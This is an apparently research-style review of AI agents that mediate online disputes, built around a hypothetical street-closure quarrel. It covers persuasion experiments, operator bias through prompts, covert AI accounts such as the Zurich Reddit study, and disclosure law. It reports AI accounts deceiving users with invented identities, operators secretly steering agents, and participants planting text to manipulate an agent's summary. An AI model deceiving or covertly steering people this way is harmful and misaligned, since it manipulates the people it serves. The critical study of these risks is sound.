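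Of the people whose chatbot constantly disagreed with them, 59% changed their stance afterwards, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot presented both sides and 33% of those whose chatbot only agreed. Disagreement had a significantly larger effect than presenting both sides. Its advantage over agreement was not significant, although the paper's summary table lists it as significant. Every group talked to a chatbot, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their stance without one. A third did so even after a chatbot had agreed with everything they said, which suggests that many had no firm view.

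People seem to have carried the chatbot's manner into their next conversation. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with the human partner, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the disagreeing one. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated the 502 exchanges as independent even though they came from only 83 people.

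This influence could be useful or harmful. If an agent sympathises with Omar in private, he may return to the thread and say "good point" to Dana more often. That might calm the quarrel, but it might also lead him to concede something he would otherwise have defended. A builder couldn't rely on trust ratings to detect this danger, because participants trusted the disagreeing chatbot least even though it changed the most minds.

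### When calm favours one side

An agent could avoid all these biases and still favour one side by asking for calm. Suppose that most residents want Mill Street closed and Omar is the only shopkeeper in the thread. Dana, one of those residents, can easily stay polite because she expects to win and her income doesn't depend on the result. Omar may lose his shop. An agent that asks the angrier person to be gentler will mostly ask Omar. He then has to defend his tone as well as argue for his shop, the neighbours see a neutral party correcting only him, and nobody has to answer his objection.

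The problem is worse when one person has wronged the other. If someone protests harassment and the agent asks both sides to soften their language, it treats the protest and the harassment as similar faults. It can also teach the harassed person that the agent will correct them if they complain.

Calming an argument can help one side more than the other, and it isn't always obvious which. Omar benefits from the street being open, as it is now, so a suggestion to leave the argument until tomorrow helps him, though a request to watch his language hurts him. Delay generally helps the side that benefits from the current arrangement, which is not always the more powerful one.

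Direct evidence on this objection is scarce because the experiments on gentler wording did not give one participant power over another. The closest test is *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether AI could help a weaker member disagree, not whether that member should be polite. The researchers put 96 people in South Korea into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus, and the instructions led the junior to prefer a riskier option.

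Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted its own gentle counterarguments to the majority. In the other half, the junior could also send private messages to GPT-4o, which paraphrased them and posted them as its own. The seniors did not know that GPT-4o's messages could come from the junior.

This disguise made the juniors feel less safe, although the researchers had expected it to protect them. On a seven-point scale, juniors rated their psychological safety (how free they felt to disagree) at 4.25 without AI, 4.08 when the AI only made its own arguments, and 3.17 when it could also relay theirs. Some juniors had hoped their opinion would carry more weight coming from the AI, but then saw the seniors dismiss it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior complained that the AI had made their idea too formal.

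An agent that softens Omar's message could cause similar harm if it removes the evidence that a real person is about to lose something. But the experiment can't show that softening caused the harm, because the AI also hid who was speaking and made juniors wait for its next turn. Each half also had only 12 juniors.

Juniors responded better to the AI's own counterarguments. They rated the overall experience at 4.92, compared with 3.79 without AI, and were more satisfied with the outcome. One said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. But across the experiment, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. As in the charity discussions, people can like a process more without gaining much influence over its result.

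The main reply to the objection is that civility helps the weaker side be heard. In the British and American experiment on counterarguments, rudeness made even evidence-based arguments look weaker to readers. Someone who is outnumbered has more to lose when readers dismiss a good argument because of its tone. The weaker side may also face more of the insults when neighbours gang up on someone, so an agent that stops the insults would help it more.

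This reply is convincing when the listener has a reason to listen. But readers in that experiment had no power over the person they were answering, and a majority that will win anyway can ignore a courteous message as easily as the seniors ignored the AI. Civility may get Omar a fairer hearing from undecided neighbours, but Dana may still not answer him.

An agent can keep much of the benefit if it removes insults and leaves accusations, demands and urgency alone. If Omar writes, "You idiot, you never asked a single shopkeeper", the agent should suggest "You never asked a single shopkeeper", not "I'd appreciate more consultation." The first suggestion is still angry, and Dana still has to say whether it is true. The agent can then ask her to answer it, so that Omar isn't the only one asked to behave better. If one person is harassing another, the operator should use moderation to stop the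 harassment before asking the person being harassed to change anything.

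## Deliberate manipulation by operators, participants and impostors

An agent can shift opinions without anyone intending it, but people could also set out to shift them. If the town council runs the agent in the Mill Street thread and has already decided to close the street, it could use the agent to steer residents towards agreeing. Dana might work out what the agent responds to and write posts to exploit that. A property company might open accounts in the names of invented neighbours. Researchers have tested what an operator could achieve far more than what participants or fake accounts could.

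### Why an operator might want a mediator

People tell a mediator what they would accept, which most persuaders have to guess. If Omar admits in private that his shop could survive a closure until noon, an agent secretly working for the council can use that limit to decide how far to push him.

Someone talking to an agent with a hidden goal would have little reason to suspect it. The participants who rated the Habermas Machine's statements as less biased than human mediators' were judging the text, not the instructions behind it. People could initially trust a manipulative agent just as much.

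The operator also influences which views reach the summary. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for teaching people to find consensus, relays a concern that summarising public input with language models concentrates the power to interpret it. Omar can check a summary of twelve messages against the thread, but hardly anyone will read everything a thousand residents write. Tessler and colleagues point out that it is already hard to tell whether a summary on that scale includes opinions the model made up.

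*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes a limit on this power. AI may discover agreement among positions people wrote themselves, but it should not generate the consensus. The Habermas Machine would break this rule because it writes its own statements. The rule would help residents trace each position to a neighbour, but the operator would still have influence, because somebody has to decide which shared positions to show first.

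### The line in Grok's instructions

The clearest evidence that an operator's instructions can bias a seemingly neutral tool comes from X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses Grok, xAI's language model, to give readers background on a post. X publishes the prompt, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run it themselves through xAI's paid interface.

The study used 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, each from a different account. Grok gave five answers for every post, with three claims per answer, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

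When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and 4% opposed it. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, plus or minus about 15 points.

The prompt contains four guidelines on what makes a good answer. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed them one at a time and reran the test. The third guideline is to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional). It accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it the remaining lean was not statistically significant.

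GPT-5.4 may have mislabelled some claims, but a constant labelling error would not explain why most of the lean disappeared with one guideline. A more serious limitation is that the audit measured what Grok wrote, not whether readers changed their minds. It also can't show what X intended. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have foreseen this effect.

So checking a de-escalation agent's prompt for partisan language is not enough to rule out bias. The council could tell its agent to "help residents appreciate shared public space", which sounds harmless but might make the agent favour closing the street. Publishing the prompt would at least let outsiders repeat the audit. If the council kept it private, residents might notice a bias but could not trace it to a particular line of the prompt.

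An operator can also deliberately bias rewritten messages. As a check on their study of unintended bias in rewriting, Tsirtsis and colleagues added a range of ideological viewpoints to the models' instructions, and the bias shifted in the expected directions. For example, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the added viewpoint became more conservative.

### How well AI persuades

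The audit shows that an operator can control an agent's slant. Experiments on open persuasion give a rough idea of how far a slanted agent could move people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how much further each persuader moved them than a non-political chat did.

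| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to short, slow messages | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. A coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Even so, no individual human persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

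The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Without limits, it wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was false.

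*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 participants and 19 models, gives more detail on what an operator could adjust:

- Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points against 8.3).
- Training a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies added 2.3 points for open models. With this method, a small model that can run on a laptop matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o.
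- Ten times as much computing power for the original training would add only about 1.6 points.
- Tailoring the argument to the individual added about 0.4 points.

The small effect of tailoring weakens part of the case against mediators. If knowing someone's reasons hardly helps a model persuade them, then Omar's private messages would do little to help an agent change his opinions. They could still hurt him in bargaining, because the agent would know what he would settle for, but these experiments did not involve bargaining.

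Combining the most effective settings would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims, because telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. An operator could therefore spread falsehoods without asking for any.

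How persuasive an agent is also depends on the model it uses. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 in November 2025. Grok 4 was the least persuasive, but it still shifted people's opinions.

In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is more reassuring about lasting opinions than about the Mill Street decision, because a shift that fades in months can still decide a vote held next week.

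### Getting people to act

An operator may be able to get people to act without changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports that conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share of people signing a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and help with planning the next step, added 23.7 points.

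The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests a form of steering that would be hard to notice. The council's agent could treat everyone's arguments fairly but encourage only supporters of the closure to attend the public meeting. Nobody's views would change, and someone checking the agent's summaries would find nothing wrong.

### From persuasion to mediation

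These figures don't carry over directly to a mediator, because the AI in the experiments could argue for one side throughout. A mediator that made 37 claims for closing Mill Street would reveal its bias. But short messages would not make an agent harmless, since the limited AI shifted opinions by nearly 10 points with only about 55 words per message.

The participants were also paid to have the conversation. Both papers warn that such engagement may be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and the petition study suggests that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI. Dana and Omar have a reason to answer a mediator, which partly overcomes that obstacle. Few Reddit users accepted an invitation to a private chat with a bot, but people in a dispute might talk to an agent for longer if it could help them get what they want. So a manipulative operator may gain more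 from a mediator's access to people with a reason to talk than from any special power to persuade.

### Whether rapport increases persuasion

People might also lower their guard with an agent that seems to care. Tessler and colleagues warn that any interaction that builds rapport, such as one-to-one coaching, carries an added risk of manipulation. Some evidence supports this warning. In the experiment with mediator bots on polarised threads, readers found the more cooperative bots' arguments stronger. Earlier research found that people who saw a fundraising chatbot as warmer tended to donate more, although donors may simply have felt more kindly towards the chatbot.

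Direct tests mostly suggest the opposite. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide whether an invented city should set aside a risk budget for its new flood barriers, as experts recommended. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then gave everyone the same counterarguments. It was warm to some participants, greeting them, praising their questions and using emojis. It also explained the arguments to some in terms of their job, studies or hobbies.

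The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive, measured by how far it shifted people's confidence in the experts. Warmth and tailoring each made the assistant less persuasive alone. Combining them restored its persuasiveness but did not raise it above the neutral version's. People who trusted the assistant more changed their minds more, but neither warmth nor tailoring worked by raising trust.

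Under all four versions, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The researchers had told the assistant not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts. It only gave counterarguments and encouraged people to reconsider. An agent can therefore follow a rule against taking sides and still change decisions if its operator chooses which arguments it presents. However, the participants knew nothing about the city beforehand, so people with a shop on the street would probably be harder to persuade.

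Emojis convey little empathy, but richer kinds of rapport did not add much persuasion either. In the experiments with 76,977 people, a prompt based on deep canvassing, the method used in the doorstep experiments, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. In the contest with human experts, people who relied mainly on stories, shared values or attentive listening persuaded no better than those who relied on facts. Walter found that opinion change was associated with learning something and trusting the source, but not with feeling that the chat had addressed one's concerns. Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot changed opinions as much as their listening one.

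So rapport seems to add little to how persuasive an argument is in a single conversation. Its greater danger may be that people come back and confide more, which these short experiments could not test. This matters for an agent that Omar might talk to every time he quarrels with somebody. To prevent it, a builder would do better to keep the part of the agent that listens to Omar from arguing for any outcome, and to delete his private messages once the dispute is over, than to make the agent cold.

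*Designed to Agree* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) describes a catalogue of manipulative chatbot designs from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. The catalogue includes chatbots that pretend to have personal experiences or present information selectively. A de-escalation agent would be pretending to have personal experiences if it told Omar that it had once nearly lost a shop too, even if this calmed him.

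### Participants who play to the agent

Participants can mislead an agent even when its operator is honest. The Habermas Machine relies on sincere opinions, and Tessler and colleagues warn that some people may learn to manipulate the result with repeated use. They call for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and for research on how to detect insincere answers and reward honest ones.

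A second assessment comes from *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes "Democracy Levels" to describe how much power an organisation has handed over to a democratic process, and a list of questions about whether the process is good enough to hold that power. It applies the questions to the Habermas Machine as an example and describes the system's robustness as "not fully tested". It names three weaknesses: people can misrepresent their views, an extreme opinion might have more influence than a moderate one, and a group can coordinate biased input.

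These judgements are based on reasoning, not on actual attacks. They carry some weight because Michiel Bakker, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to build the Habermas Machine. According to the paper, the critique round may offer some protection, since other participants can object to a skewed statement.

The damage a false or extreme opinion does depends on how the agent combines opinions. Suppose five residents say how many hours Mill Street should close on Saturdays, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 4, 6 and 6. The average is 4.4. If Omar, who wants 2, claims to want 0, the average falls to 4. The median, the middle answer in order of size, is 4 either way, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. A chatbot that reads the thread and writes a summary follows no such rule, so nobody can work out in advance how much an extreme message would change the summary.

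The Habermas Machine's use of rankings limits exaggeration, because a person can't rank an option lower than last. But a strongly worded opinion could distort the predicted rankings. The participants' own votes should correct some of these errors if a fair statement is on the shortlist.

Misreporting can also affect a trade, because a mediator that looks for exchanges relies on what each side says about its priorities. If Dana pretends that the afternoon matters to her, giving it up will look like a concession, and the agent may ask Omar for something in return. Human mediators face the same problem and can sometimes ask for evidence. An agent could do so too, for example by asking Omar for his hourly takings.

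Coordination is easier in small groups. The Habermas Machine experiments used groups of up to five, so three people who agreed on their answers beforehand would be a majority. Tessler and colleagues suggest handling larger groups in layers, partly so that people can inspect the statements at each one. For example, a thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would look for agreement at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally across all of them.

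The layers would protect against coordination only if the operator assigned seats at random. Fifty people working together would then average one for every two tables, but if they could pick their own seats, they could form a majority at eight.

A participant can manipulate the agent without lying, by provoking someone else. An agent that responds to insults will correct whoever loses their temper, so Dana could politely needle Omar until he calls her an idiot and the agent tells him off in front of the neighbours. This risk is an inference from how insult detectors work, not an experimental finding. An agent that reads the whole exchange would be harder to exploit than one that scores single comments. The operator could also look for people who are never corrected but whose opponents repeatedly are.

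Language models can also mistake text in a message for an instruction. A participant could address text to the model instead of the neighbours to try to change how it summarises the thread. Nobody has a complete defence against this, but the operator can limit the harm by preventing the agent from acting on its own and by letting participants correct a summary before anyone relies on it.

### When agents speak for people

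Some participants may soon have AI agents deliberate for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where each user's agent learns their views in an interview and then joins discussions in their absence. The agents write and rank possible consensus statements. The researchers worry that an agent trying to get its own statement chosen may stop representing its user's views faithfully. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has submitted, and a weekly email points them to an action that may have misrepresented them.

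The platform's data show a different problem more clearly. Opinions that the agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview about the topic, on a scale where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

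These agents sounded coordinated even though nobody had coordinated them. If residents used such agents in the Mill Street discussion, a mediator might mistake a language model's tendencies for broad agreement in the town. Repeated wording would also be a less reliable sign of a campaign, because honest users' agents would produce it too.

### Covert accounts and invented neighbours

An impostor could steer a dispute without controlling the official agent or having a real stake in the outcome. A covert account could pose as a reasonable neighbour who only wants everyone to get along, while proposing the compromise its owner prefers. If the owner's other accounts welcomed the idea, a view that hardly anyone held could look like common ground, and anyone who objected would seem unwilling to settle the dispute.

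Researchers have shown that covert peacemaking accounts are feasible. Munger used accounts with invented identities to reply to racist slurs. The purpose was benign, but the most effective replies seemed to work by making people believe that a member of their own group had objected. Researchers at the University of Zurich later ran undisclosed AI accounts on ChangeMyView, but their aim was to change opinions, not calm quarrels.

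*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters and other members of the public. This does not establish that a political operation has used AI accounts posing as peacemakers.

Larger coordinated networks are still mostly a forecast. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI agents that imitate human social behaviour and adapt as they go. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) says there is no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale.

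The later paper distinguishes between using AI to write more propaganda, using it to run a network of invented personas from the centre, and releasing a swarm. In a swarm, many agents keep lasting identities, divide up the work and adjust to how people respond. There is better evidence for the first use, which is the simplest. In one state-backed campaign, the operators published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

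The researchers expect operations that combine people and AI to come before fully autonomous ones. People would supply local knowledge, credibility and strategy, while AI would supply translation, volume and consistent personas. Combined operations also seem more likely in a small community, because a language model might lack local details, such as which shop used to be a bakery, that a resident could provide.

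The paper concentrates on Mali and Ethiopia, where online quarrels can feed into armed conflict. Manipulation there could make people less willing to take part in real peacebuilding. Low internet use gives only partial protection. About 36% of people in the Africa region were online in 2025, but they include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders whose views reach people who are offline by radio and word of mouth. A message passed on this way may lose any clue that it came from software.

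Something similar could happen in Dana and Omar's town if the council treated the thread as a survey of residents. Ten fake neighbours could then influence the decision without persuading Dana or Omar. The council can reduce this risk by using the thread to collect arguments and counting support only among confirmed residents. Omar's point about the rent would still need an answer, however many accounts called for compromise.

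## Disclosure, consent and the law

Counting only confirmed residents protects the town from fake neighbours, but Dana and Omar also need to know about the council's own agent. From an "AI" label alone, they would know that they aren't talking to a neighbour, but not who wrote the agent's instructions, what its goal is or how to make it stop.

### What the operator has to decide

In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers posted in communities of conspiracy believers from accounts whose profiles identified them as research bots, but the posts themselves carried no such notice. The researchers acknowledge that some members may not have realised they were part of a study, and recommend labelling accounts. A de-escalation agent should identify itself in every message, because few people in the middle of a quarrel will open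 a profile.

The agent should also state its purpose, and its operator may have more than one. The council's agent could say: "I'm an AI run by the town council, which has proposed closing Mill Street. My job is to keep this discussion civil. You can read my instructions here, or reply 'stop' and I won't write to you again." Mentioning the proposal is awkward for the council, but it gives Omar a reason to check the agent's summaries.

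Whose consent the operator needs depends on what the agent does. A reasonable starting point would be:

| What the agent does | Who should agree first | Who should be able to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests wording for Omar's draft | Omar | Omar |
| Replies in public to an insult | The community, through its moderators | Moderators for the whole forum, each user for replies to them |
| Talks privately with Omar | Omar | Omar |
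| Mediates between Dana and Omar | Both | Either of them |
| Facilitates a group discussion | Everyone who joins, after a notice | Moderators or the group |

Mediation requires both people's consent, so either should be able to end it. Omar could then stop it just as it reached a point he wanted to avoid, but Dana could still ask a moderator for help. When the agent replies publicly to an insult from Omar, it can't sensibly ask his permission first. The moderators' consent has to stand in for his, although he may have joined the forum years before they switched the agent on.

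### Whether a label makes the agent less effective

*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* reports lower ratings for facilitators labelled as AI, which gives operators some reason to worry that people will ignore an agent that discloses it is software. However, the project's summary doesn't give the size of the difference, and people can rate a facilitator lower and still calm down when it speaks.

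Telling people that an agent is an AI seems to matter little when its job is to supply arguments. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes research in which talking to an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether they thought it was a machine or a person. The bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* also worked when people knew it was a bot.

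But whether people heed a request to calm down may depend more on who is asking. Munger's most effective replies appeared to come from a popular member of the recipient's own group, and one of the seniors in the South Korean experiment ignored a message because an AI had sent it. An AI label might therefore weaken "please stop" more than it weakens a proposal to close the street only until noon. This is a guess, because none of the field experiments on insults and hate speech compared labelled with unlabelled replies.

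*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) used a design that could settle the question. The researchers gave awards to Reddit users from two kinds of account running on the same software. One kind had a profile that began, "I'm a bot, beep boop", and the other claimed to belong to a longtime fan of Reddit. This isolates the effect of the label well, but it required lying to some users, and the researchers asked nobody for consent. They planned to explain the experiment afterwards in a public post. An operator could avoid the lie by having human moderators send a reminder to some users under their own names while the agent sends the same words to others under its label.

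### Asking first, and passing as a member

*Taming Toxic Talk* sought consent from both moderators and individual users. Four interested moderators took the proposal to their teams, and the seven communities that joined gave the researchers access to their moderation records. The institutional review board at the researchers' university, the committee that checks research on people, also approved the study. Each user then received an invitation through the moderators' own message channel. It first said that the sender was a bot designed by researchers, then linked to details of the study and its data and asked adults who wanted to chat to reply "yes".

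This disclosure was still incomplete. The second wave's invitation didn't mention toxic comments and called the project a study of chatbot design, while the chatbot's instructions said that researchers were testing whether it could make people less toxic. The linked document may have explained this purpose, but anyone who replied without opening it would have missed the explanation. Fewer people accepted this invitation than the first wave's franker one, but their conversations were friendlier, which may tempt operators to be vague too.

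Hemphill and colleagues made their bots look like ordinary Reddit users. They created several accounts with usernames that Reddit had suggested, subscribed them to various communities, and built up a history of harmless comments, such as advice on choosing a tablet. They kept commenting by hand during the experiment, and wrote more comments from every account than the bot did. They also wrote the bot's replies to sound like Reddit comments, with lines such as "I love this sub when we stay friendly" that imply the writer is a member of the community.

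The researchers kept the bot out of communities that explicitly banned bots, and ran a pilot to check for obvious harm. But a community without such a ban hasn't agreed to host bots that pass for members. The paper describes no notice to users, no consent and no debriefing (telling people about a study after it ends). It also mentions no ethics review, although one may have taken place. The results are less useful to an operator who discloses that its bots are bots, because recipients in the study had every reason to think that a person had replied.

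### The University of Zurich experiment

In March 2025, researchers told the moderators of ChangeMyView that they had been running undisclosed AI accounts on the forum for several months. The moderators told its members in late April, in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The accounts had replied to people who asked for arguments against their own views. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that this was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political discussion, so the project's goals were close to those of a de-escalation agent.

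The accounts used invented identities. One claimed to be a male survivor of rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used a second language model to guess the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes this model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

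ChangeMyView users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. It gives success rates of 18% for replies tailored to the recipient, 17% for generic replies and about 3% for human users. But 137 deltas from 1,783 comments is about 8%, so the higher rates must leave out some of the comments. The AI accounts could also invent whatever experience suited the argument, so the comparison with human users doesn't isolate how well AI argues. If the rates are right, profiling people without their permission raised the success rate by about one percentage point.

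The moderators said they would have refused if the researchers had asked. They filed a complaint with the university, asked for an apology, and urged it to advise against publication and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. They also said the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands. Before anyone complained, Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of the researchers' 34 original accounts, but the other 13 went on posting.

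The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Afterwards the university said the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but it judged the risks to users minimal. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also says the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards. The researchers decided not to publish their results and later apologised in full.

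The researchers at first defended the experiment by saying that it would work only if people were unaware of it. Earlier studies had mostly paid people to talk to an AI, which reveals little about how they respond to covert manipulation. The researchers also said that they had read every comment before posting it, and that their 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible in a forum that received about 7,000 a day.

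The researchers were right that paid experiments can mislead, as chatbots' success with paid participants and failure on Reddit suggests. But that doesn't justify the rest of the design. They could have tested unlabelled AI without inventing a rape survivor or profiling anyone, and they could have told the moderators without telling every user. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers, especially those who ask first. Researchers who expect a refusal should find another forum or change the study rather than go ahead without asking.

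Reading each comment for harmful content also misses the harm to the forum as a whole. Members go there to argue with people, and some will now wonder whether a stranger's story is real. That doubt would also make honest peacemakers' work harder, because a patient, sympathetic reply may look like a bot wrote it.

Researchers have suggested several ways to run such studies more fairly. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analysed the released comments, suggests consulting communities, disclosing AI authorship and banning invented identities. PRIM&R's *Discussion Guide and Transcript* (2024) describes a Reddit community, Indian Country, that runs its own approval process for research. When researchers can't get consent beforehand, Zong and Matias (2022), in *Bartleby*, discuss explaining the study afterwards and letting people opt out. Participants can then withdraw their data, but withdrawing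 it can't undo a conversation that changed their minds.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act treats disclosure and manipulation separately. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. An organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name can be a provider, so a council that commissions an AI mediator may be one.

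This duty doesn't cover everyone an agent affects. If Omar uses an assistant to reword his message, he is interacting with AI but Dana is not, so the duty gives her no right to a notice. Another part of Article 50 covers AI-written text that an organisation publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest. It could apply to the council's summary of the thread, unless a person reviews the summary and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

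The ban on manipulation is in Article 5 and has applied since 2 February 2025. Besides a separate rule on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, it prohibits an AI system only if all of these are true:

- it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones
- it aims to distort people's behaviour, or does so in effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
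- it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made
- that decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

American state laws are mostly narrower. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits passing a bot off as human to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote in an election. Clearly disclosing that it is a bot avoids liability. Utah and Maine have disclosure laws for AI in consumer transactions, which would rarely cover a forum mediator. Since January 2026, another California law has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think they were human. It might apply to a private agent designed to keep Omar company over many conversations, but probably not to one that messages him after an insult. States revise these laws often, so an operator should check the current text before launching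 an agent.

Platform rules can be stricter than the law. Reddit prohibits misleading impersonation and requires users to follow each community's rules, so an agent may be allowed in one community and banned in another. The subreddit ChangeMyView, for example, bans undisclosed AI. X's developer rules require a bot account to make clear that it is a bot and who is responsible for it. X's automation rules allow automated replies only to people who have requested or clearly invited contact, and require X's approval for replies written by AI. An agent that answered strangers' insults on X would probably break the rule on uninvited replies even if it were labeled as a bot.

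### A labelled mediator and an unlabelled one

Suppose the town is in the EU and the council runs a mediator called "Chris" without labelling it as AI. Even if Chris treats Dana and Omar fairly and doesn't steer anyone, it breaks the disclosure duty unless residents can easily tell that it is AI. On Reddit, it would also risk breaking the impersonation rule if it claimed to live on Mill Street. In California, the bot law would probably not apply, because Chris isn't selling anything or trying to influence an election.

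Now suppose the council labels the agent as AI but secretly instructs it to favour the closure. The agent leaves the rent out of its summaries and repeats every argument for a car-free street. The label satisfies the EU's disclosure duty and avoids liability under California's bot law. To use the EU's ban, Omar would have to show that the agent was deceptive, impaired residents' judgement and changed a decision, and that significant harm was at least likely. Losing his shop might count as significant harm, but he would struggle to prove that the summaries changed the decision. The rules therefore deal more easily with a fair mediator that isn't disclosed as AI than with a labelled one that is secretly biased. Tsirtsis and colleagues also conclude that existing EU legislation may not be enough to deal with AI that shapes opinion by mediating between people.

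In one experiment, a chatbot's hidden slant had little effect on the views of people who knew they were using a chatbot. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as much.

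This is reassuring about everyday chatbots, which can't make users talk about politics, but less so about a mediator, because the whole thread is about Mill Street and the agent can bring up the closure in every message. The result for open persuasion also shows that knowing an AI is trying to persuade them doesn't make people immune to its arguments.

Telling people about a slant can still help. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The model was less persuasive when the researchers had told people that it was biased against their side. But the model was correcting a false belief, so the warning made people less willing to accept a correction. A false accusation of bias could make an honest mediator less persuasive too, and Dana or Omar might make one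 whenever the agent said something inconvenient.

The council's best defence against such an accusation is to publish the agent's full instructions, as X did for Grok's explanations, and to say what it wants to happen to Mill Street. It should also publish any changes to the instructions. If the council has a stake in the result, it could let someone without one, such as a mediator whom Dana and Omar both accept, write the instructions and control the off switch.

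## Testing an agent before and during use

Residents who read the agent's published instructions know what the council has asked it to do, but not how it behaves in a quarrel. A builder can test this with simulated quarrels, then a bias audit, then a randomised trial, and then ongoing checks while the agent is in use. The cheaper tests come first because they can reveal bad behaviour before the agent upsets anyone.

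### Looking for failures in simulated quarrels

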